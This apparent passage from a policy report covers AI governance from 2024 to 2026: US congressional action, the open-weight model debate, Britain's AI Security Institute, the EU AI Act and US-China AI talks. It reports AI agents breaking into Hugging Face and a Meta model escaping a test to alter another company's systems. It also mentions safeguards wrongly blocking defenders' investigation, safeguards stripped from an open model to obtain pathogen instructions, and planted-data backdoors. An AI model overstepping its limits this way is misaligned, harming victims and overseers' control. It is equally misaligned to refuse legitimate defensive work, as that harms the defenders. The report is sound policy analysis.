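Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, told CNN that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with congressional authority. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would protect anyone or merely serve as public relations. Their concerns were reasonable, because the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting and its charter gives it only 120 days. It can recommend a reporting requirement, but Trump or a later president could ignore the recommendation.

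Kupor's defence was that the technology changes too fast for legislation. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that later backfire. Jake Sullivan had taken a similar view. The argument is strong against a fixed list of dangerous abilities, or a threshold of computing power like the one in Biden's order. It is much weaker against a duty to report break-ins, because new models will not change what counts as a break-in. Congress could also write the duty into law and let an agency update the details, as it does in many other industries.

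Kupor also assumes that officials without rules will leave companies alone. But officials shut down Anthropic's models in June even though there were no rules. A company could reasonably prefer a law that specifies in advance when the government may step in.

### Congress and the November elections

By mid-September, Congress had given up on acting on AI before the elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window "essentially shut". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement among members, while Trump remained opposed to regulation.

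On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and from January they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). This is weak evidence of concern about dangerous models, because the poll combined AI with data centres, which many voters blame for higher electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Platformer's Casey Newton listed high prices, the war with Iran and corruption among the causes of the Republican defeat, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

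The result affects control of hearings and subpoenas more than which bills can become law. Trump told *The New York Times* that he had "total veto power" but was open to good ideas (Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026)). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the AI newsletter Transformer, still expects a law on frontier models in the first months of 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it.

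Congress would have to decide whether such a law should override state rules. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and Trahan, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lieu, elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post on 18 November, is drafting a testing and auditing bill that would also let those laws stand. He still wants his Kill Switch Act passed before January. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage.

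Democrats had not agreed on who should write the law either. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. On 1 December, Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee.

Congress looked more likely to pass a law on chips before the end of the year. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. American officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China,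 and the scandal gave members of both parties a new reason to seek tighter export controls in the annual defence bill.

### The December deadlines

Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models when the Force met the six companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced for carrying out the accord. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and is to announce how it will ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording closely describes the Hugging Face breach, and it is the most specific promise officials had obtained about loss of control.

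The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for these controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance. An auditor who starts work on 31 December could therefore have no agreed standard to audit against for the first month.

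## Open-weight models in official thinking, 2024 to 2026

Officials cannot recall an open-weight model with a letter like the one Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic in June 2026, so if they want to stop an open release, they have to act before it happens, when they know least about what the model can do.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse, ban users and improve the safeguards. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but anyone with the weights can reverse that training, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how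 to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered. The test doesn't show that the instructions would work, but the developer of a closed model could have seen the request.

Openness also has benefits that officials want to keep. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and nobody else can alter the model or switch it off. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. The staff used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

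### The marginal-risk test of 2024

On 30 July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the study of open weights that Biden had ordered. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the weights of the systems then available. It argued that open models let small companies, researchers and nonprofits build on work they could not afford to do themselves.

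NTIA reached this conclusion by asking about "marginal risk", which Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains as the specific risk of open weights, leaving aside the risks of AI in general. Suppose a gang could break into 40 hospitals a year with existing tools and paid models, and 45 with a new open model. The marginal risk of publishing that model would be five more hospitals a year, which officials would weigh against the benefits of release.

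The test is fair to any single model, but it can miss risk that builds up over a series of them. If the next open model also adds five hospitals, officials will compare it with the new total of 45 and again find a small difference. After six such releases the gang is breaking into 70 hospitals a year, although no single release looked very dangerous. NTIA's call for continuous monitoring partly addressed this, since someone who tracks the total can see it rising. NTIA's advice also covered only current systems, which left a later government free to restrict more capable ones.

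At the time, Washington's main worry about China was that it would use American open models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the army, had adapted Meta's Llama for military purposes. In response, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for the ENFORCE Act. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* warned that this bill could effectively stop American developers from publishing weights. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025, by contrast, exempted weights that anyone could download.

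### Open models as an instrument of influence

DeepSeek's R1, released that same month, gave politicians a different reason to care about open weights. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at an April 2025 hearing on DeepSeek that America risked losing its leadership in the world's AI infrastructure if China surpassed it in open-weight models (Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *Transcript*).

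Trump's AI Action Plan adopted this reasoning in July. It said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, by Rogin and Frankel, quotes this passage as a prediction of what followed. The plan let each developer decide whether to publish weights, but it called for the government to encourage open models, partly by helping start-ups and academics get computing power.

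In practice the two administrations had nearly the same policy, since neither restricted publication, but they justified it differently. NTIA valued openness mainly because it helped American researchers and small firms, and it assessed whether the added danger was tolerable. Trump's advisers also counted influence abroad as a benefit, and they did not repeat the risk assessment in their passage on open models.

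Official encouragement of open-weight models did not give America the lead. According to Rogin and Frankel, Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, nearly tripled between January and summer 2026, to almost 60 per cent. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came within three points of the best closed American model on a widely used index of AI performance.

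### The exemption of August 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived discussion of restricting open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia's Blackwell chips and of distilling American models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the administration was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. In late July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, signed an open letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued, among other things, that customers want to avoid being locked into one supplier (text in Microsoft, 2026).

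On 4 August White House officials explained their voluntary testing framework to AI companies. It covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to *The Wall Street Journal* (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Bloomberg's sources said that Chinese open models were exempt too (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, citing American coverage, added that officials might still review an open model later if its abilities jumped (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown to outsiders.

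The exemption seems backwards, because officials ask to see closed models but skip open-weight ones, which nobody can withdraw after release. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives Meta as an example. During a test, the company's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would apparently put it outside the framework.

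There are practical reasons for the exemption. Since Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer, the review would have burdened only American open developers, whom the administration wanted to help. Those developers were also behind the frontier, and Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have reached the threshold. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that day that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. Government testers can also download any open model once it is out. According to The Decoder, CAISI and UK AISI did this with Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did nothing to stop them from developing cyber attacks. Such a test helps defenders know what to expect, but it comes too late to prevent the release.

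MacCarthy credits the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Nvidia benefits when companies run their own models, because many of them will buy its chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory reviews of both open and closed models. His company sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Neither company's position is good evidence of how dangerous open models are.

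### Four to seven months

The value of reviewing closed models depends on how long it takes an open model to match them. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated this delay for hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them in simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

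On the short tasks, the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put open models' lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for those released between January and September 2025.

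Suppose an American company has a closed model ready on 1 September, and an open model will match it four to seven months after the closed model's release. The company could release its model to hospitals and other defenders at once, or let the government examine it for 30 days first. The effect of the delay depends on whether the open developers need access to the closed model, perhaps to distil it, or are progressing independently.

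| Policy | Defenders get the closed model | An open model matches it | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 September | 1 January to 1 April | 4 to 7 months |
| 30-day review, open developers need the closed model | 1 October | 1 February to 1 May | 4 to 7 months |
| 30-day review, open developers work independently | 1 October | 1 January to 1 April | 3 to 6 months |

The review doesn't lengthen the hospitals' head start in either case, and in the last case it shortens it. Under the 90-day review in the draft order of May, independent open developers would leave hospitals a head start of only one to four months. The government benefits instead, because it has the model from 1 September. The review can do more good than harm if officials use that month to repair their own systems and warn software makers about the flaws the model finds, but not if they only test the model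 and file the results while everyone else waits.

The estimate is rough. It covers two open models, and the older closed models they matched came out before Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's researchers said the results could not be used to predict how soon an open model would repeat the jump that Mythos had made. They did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so the real lag may be a little shorter. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse in the simulated network than a non-frontier closed model seven months older, so its lag there was longer than the published range suggests. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not cover biological weapons.

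UK AISI also measured the lag from public release dates. Companies use new models internally before they sell them, so open models are further behind the best model that exists than behind the best one on sale.

Price matters as well as the lag. A full run in the simulated network cost about $85 with the older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal may accept a weaker model if about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost the same as one with the older closed models.

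### The House report and its three worries

In October 2026 the administration began to speak more warily about open models. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's AI task force, told CNBC on 16 October that open-source models could serve good or "nefarious" purposes once released into the "digital atmosphere", Asianet Newsable reported. He proposed no restriction. By 19 October the Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

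On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open models. Their foreword compares the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The announcement of the report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), used the same image of addiction as Lutnick did in 2025, when he hoped to keep Chinese developers addicted to American chips.

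The chairmen moved between three worries: that anyone can misuse a powerful open model, that American companies are coming to depend on China, and that American developers are losing customers. Only the first would apply if an American company had published Zhipu's latest model. Criminals could misuse it just as easily, but it would create no dependence on China, and America would be gaining market share.

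The most alarming evidence was of misuse. The chairmen cited public reports that someone had broken into several large South Korean banks that autumn with a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. They also wrote that in September, five months after Mythos Preview appeared, an unnamed American developer had found Zhipu's newest open model comparable to it at building complete cyber exploits. The developer may compete with Zhipu, but a five-month gap is within UK AISI's range and close to the six months David Sacks had predicted in May. The chairmen concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind". The gap had hardly changed, but a model six months behind the frontier could now do what had frightened officials in April.

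The argument about dependence was weaker. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, called the report "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks to companies, since any AI system may have flaws that ordinary tests miss. Lohn (2026) gave better evidence in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He cited a finding that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs, and studies showing that 250 planted documents can give a model a hidden trigger. He was explaining why Beijing might distrust American models, so the fear exists on both sides. The House report has a classified annex, which may contain more evidence.

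The Huawei comparison is also imperfect because a company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing does. But the company may come to rely on newer versions, which Beijing could withhold, and the chairmen say replacing a model can take months. Cursor, a coding platform built partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told them it might phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Another possible reason is that its new owner, SpaceX, develops the competing Grok models (Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*).

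The loss of customers is the best documented of the three. According to Uren, American models cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text as Chinese ones, and in August 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter went to open models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most companies do, which would exaggerate the share. But its figures exclude companies that run open models on their own machines, so the true share could be higher or lower.

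The chairmen's 12 recommendations included banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). These measures would reduce dependence on Chinese models but would not stop a gang from using one to attack a power company. The report also proposed a national programme to build American open models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to frontier models for training. Uren welcomed this as the best idea in the report, and it would help with dependence and lost customers. But if the programme worked, it would make misuse easier, because a gang could download the American models too.

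### Restriction or openness

Supporters of restriction argue that if a model can help thousands of people attack hospitals, even one mistaken release is too many, because no later rule can undo it. The AI policy blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks.

The usual objection to an American ban is that it would stop law-abiding companies while criminals downloaded the weights from abroad. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. He compares this to gun control, which works in many countries although some criminals still get guns. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, since copying a file is much easier than smuggling a gun. But the largest open models need expensive servers that few gangs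 own. Rules for cloud companies could therefore make misuse harder, though they would not stop a foreign intelligence service with its own data centres.

Opponents of reviewing open models also say that testing the models' safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, through distillation or further training. This is a poor answer, because a closed model's developer may notice and cut off access. It would be better to test an open model with its safeguards already removed, since criminals will use that version.

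The case for openness is strongest on defence. The companies that signed the July letter argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and Hugging Face's experience supports that argument. A government could instead give trusted defenders closed models with fewer filters, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. That helps the organisations on the list, but Hugging Face needed help in the middle of an attack, and Lutnick's letter had cut off even the approved users of Mythos 5 for two weeks. Defenders with their own copy of an open model would have kept their access. These are good reasons to keep capable open models available, but they don't show that every new model should be released openly as soon as it is ready.

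Some analysts favoured measures that would not restrict publication. The Atlantic Council urged officials to "regulate conduct, not code", which works for criminals the police can reach. CNAS (2026) opposed both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and wanted direct action to weaken China's AI developers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints after a developer has lost control of its weights. In November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely, which may slow the next Chinese model but cannot affect models already published.

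MacCarthy thinks the remaining problem is jurisdiction, and that the United States should require safety reviews for any model sold in its market, then use that requirement to bargain with China over dangerous releases. The requirement would put some pressure on companies such as Moonshot, which want American customers. It would put much less on a developer content to give its weights away, unless Beijing also wanted to stop the release.

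## Britain, the European Union and China, 2024 to 2026

Washington could shut down a model that Anthropic ran on American servers, but British and European officials have no such power over the American and Chinese companies that build nearly all the leading models. They therefore have to judge the danger of systems they sometimes cannot examine. British ministers have relied on a scientific institute that asks developers for access, while the European Union has imposed legal duties on developers. China has strong developers of its own. Its leaders say they want to prevent terrorists from obtaining AI, but they object to American controls meant to limit China's access to it.

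### Britain renames its institute

Keir Starmer's Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Starmer kept the AI Safety Institute that Rishi Sunak had founded and made Peter Kyle technology secretary. Matt Clifford, who had prepared Sunak's summit at Bletchley, wrote the new government's plan for using AI to raise growth. Clifford had warned publicly in 2023 about AI-assisted biological weapons and may still have held that view, but Starmer made him his adviser on AI opportunities.

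On 14 February 2025 Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the public would expect such an institute to study grave dangers and leave questions of bias and free speech to politicians. The new name could also easily be seen as an attempt to please Washington, because three days earlier Vice President Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's statement.

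The institute's research changed less than its name. Kyle's list of subjects still included chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and the ways AI might undermine human control. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes his assurance that the work "won't change". It also announces a new team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse, including fraud and the making of child abuse images. When the American institute was renamed four months later, Howard Lutnick presented the change as a relief for innovators. Kyle had presented his as a sharper focus on dangerous users, which kept more attention on proliferation.

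### The bill that did not come

The British government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it did not introduce a bill. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. A dispute over copyright and AI training also delayed it.

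In September 2025 Liz Kendall replaced Kyle, and Kanishka Narayan became the minister for AI. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, took over from Clifford as the prime minister's AI adviser, which gave the institute's scientists a direct route to Downing Street.

Narayan raised legislation again in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organisations. He said that a major cyber attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable" and that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. Ministers would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords, to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, rather than introduce a frontier AI bill.

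Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected that he had announced no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even the duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and she thought it might fall on the victims alone. In that case, a hospital hacked by an AI agent would have to tell the government, while the company that built the agent could stay silent, even though it would probably know more about what the agent did.

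### Testing by permission

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave ministers an assessment from outside Anthropic. But the institute has no legal right to see a model. In September Politico reported, citing two anonymous people, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had tested them. In a letter that month, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear when it released Mythos 5.1 that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

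Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports as fact that the Trump administration blocked foreign testers, but the Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. The institute's letter does not make clear whether Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 on its own initiative or at officials' request.

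In his October speech, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. The testing had required weeks of talks with the American government and the companies, some held at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. When reporters asked about access, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Sunak had announced in 2023 that the leading companies would let governments test their models, but his successors were still negotiating access in 2026.

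Ministers had more control over Britain's own defences. Government staff used frontier models to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in public systems, and a central monitoring service cut the average time for repairing a known flaw from 50 days to eight. Faster repairs give criminals less time to exploit a flaw in government systems after it becomes public, but neither measure protects against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, is to lead a cross-government programme on cyber defence.

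The government also promised an additional £120 million for UK AISI on 24 October, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Sunak had started the taskforce that became the institute with £100 million. Two days before the announcement, organisations around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses. The budget was due on 28 October, so officials had almost certainly settled the sums before the shutdowns.

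### What the institute preserved

UK AISI has survived a change of governing party and at least one change of technology secretary. By October 2026 Britain also had a new chancellor, John Healey. His statement in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) covers workers' worries and growth, and the section on security includes a commitment to manage cyber and biological threats. Each new minister inherited scientists who already knew how to test a model for help with weapons, so the government did not have to start by hiring them when Mythos appeared.

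It is harder to show that the institute kept the risk high among ministers' priorities. Its scientists published worrying results throughout 2024 and 2025, while ministers talked mostly about growth and let the bill be delayed. Ministers returned to legislation and emergency planning after the break-ins of 2026. They might have lost interest altogether without the institute, but this cannot be tested. The American record suggests that such institutes have limited influence on priorities, because scientists at CAISI also kept testing through 2025 while the White House ranked misuse by criminals and amateurs low. An institute of this kind preserves knowledge and speeds up a response once a minister wants one, but has much less influence over whether the minister wants one.

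### The European Union's legal definition

European officials approached the same danger through product law. The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Act defines a "systemic risk" as a risk from the most advanced abilities of such models that could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The preamble lists several proliferation risks, including models that make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop or acquire, and models with offensive cyber abilities. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

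The Act presumes that a model has these advanced abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. GPT-4 would probably have exceeded the European threshold but fallen well short of the American one. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. Developers of models in either group must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

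Independent experts filled in the details in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. They singled out four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyber attacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. For weapons and cyber attacks, a developer has to consider whether its model would significantly lower the barrier for attackers or significantly increase the damage they could do. A model could lower the barrier by making an unskilled gang competent, or increase the damage by letting a foreign intelligence service that can already carry out attacks target a thousand networks at once.

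The Act is also stricter than American policy on open-weight models. Developers who publish their weights are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model poses a systemic risk. Meta or Moonshot would therefore have to assess a powerful flaw-finding model before offering it in Europe, whereas the White House left open models out of its testing framework in August 2026. If Moonshot broke the rules, the Commission could fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

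### Mythos seen from Brussels

These duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so they gave European officials no right to examine Mythos. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and Lutnick's June letter cut off every foreign user of Mythos 5. If no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at its release, neither did the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties.

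European law is therefore weakest when a developer withholds a model from Europe because it considers the model too dangerous. Suppose Anthropic kept such a model for American customers. The Commission would have little basis for demanding tests, yet a criminal who hijacked one of those customers' accounts could use the model against a hospital in Lyon. Unlike a hospital in Ohio, that hospital could not have used the model to repair its network first. Officials in Brussels would have to rely on what the company, the Americans or the British chose to tell them. They have no intelligence service of their own, since national security remains the responsibility of the member states.

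Europe's leaders also became more interested in growth. At the Paris summit in February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, and in the same week the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. But the systemic-risk duties took effect that August. Trump could revoke Biden's reporting rules in a day, and British ministers could decline to introduce a bill. Von der Leyen would have needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to repeal the duties.

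### What Chinese officials say

Chinese leaders have both warned about malicious users and complained about American controls since at least October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. He announced it the day after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. In the initiative, China calls on governments to work together against misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups, and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. China also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, and encourages developers to share their work under open-source terms.

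In this account, every state has an equal right to develop AI and the dangerous recipient is a private group, whereas the American officials who wrote the chip controls saw the Chinese state as the danger. Both governments can therefore promise to stop dangerous AI from spreading and still disagree about most of what Washington does to stop it.

At a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He asked for systems of early warning and emergency response. The published summary is much more about development than risk, and above all about China's need to master advanced chips and basic software itself.

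The most specific Chinese statement on proliferation is the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which technical bodies under the cyberspace regulator issued in September 2025. The framework warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that existing controls might then fail. It also discusses loss of control over AI, and notes that open-source release can pass a model's flaws to everyone who builds on it and make misuse easier for criminals. The framework is guidance and doesn't forbid publishing models.

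Chen (2026) reports in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the regulator was publicly warning of "extreme AI loss of control risks" by late August 2026. In the same week, a blog affiliated with state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. Other Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the race, and predicted that more curbs would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient (Asia Times, 2026).

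The warnings are probably sincere, since an AI system that helps a criminal rob a bank in New York can help him rob one in Shanghai. Chinese leaders also have an unusually strong interest in preventing any group at home from acquiring power they do not control. But in 2026 Beijing let Moonshot and Zhipu publish the weights of models that were good at cyber attacks, which brought China influence abroad and made it impossible to keep those models from terrorists. Officials either thought the added danger was small or valued the influence more.

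### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). In their summaries, the Americans also raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but says the two sides identified risks that needed further work.

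In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan writes that this seemingly uncontroversial statement took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had resisted similar language elsewhere, so China had to accept a visible difference with a close partner. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the essays published by Brookings, calls the agreement "largely symbolic", though he thinks it showed that rivals can agree on dangers they both find unacceptable. The agreement restrains what the two governments do with their own weapons, so it did not concern proliferation.

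### Bessent takes over the talks

The Geneva talks did not resume after Trump's return to office. Trump and Xi spoke in favour of cooperation on AI when they met in South Korea in 2025, but they did not agree on a new dialogue between their governments until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos five weeks earlier. Trump said on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chip, according to The Next Web.

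Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, led the American side, as he already did on trade and the response to Mythos. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk America faced in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Chen's sources said that by early September the Americans wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyber attacks, and had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information. The Americans were also worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos and wanted to raise the distillation of American models. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, sounded out the Chinese on these proposals.

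On 20 September Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, negotiated for 12 hours at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Much of the agenda was trade. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, contains one sentence on AI. Bessent gave reporters much more detail, saying that the two sides would set up an "incident line" and then discuss protocols for the worst dangers, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*).

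Bessent still wanted America to stay ahead, as he had in June, but he now proposed working with China against two dangers that do not depend on which country is ahead. The July break-in at Hugging Face had plainly affected him. He blamed it on OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

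Trump and Xi approved the plan at their Washington summit days later. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, and said both sides would now use Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Two days after the summit ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman still called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". He welcomed it as an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Safak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

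### Shenzhen

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

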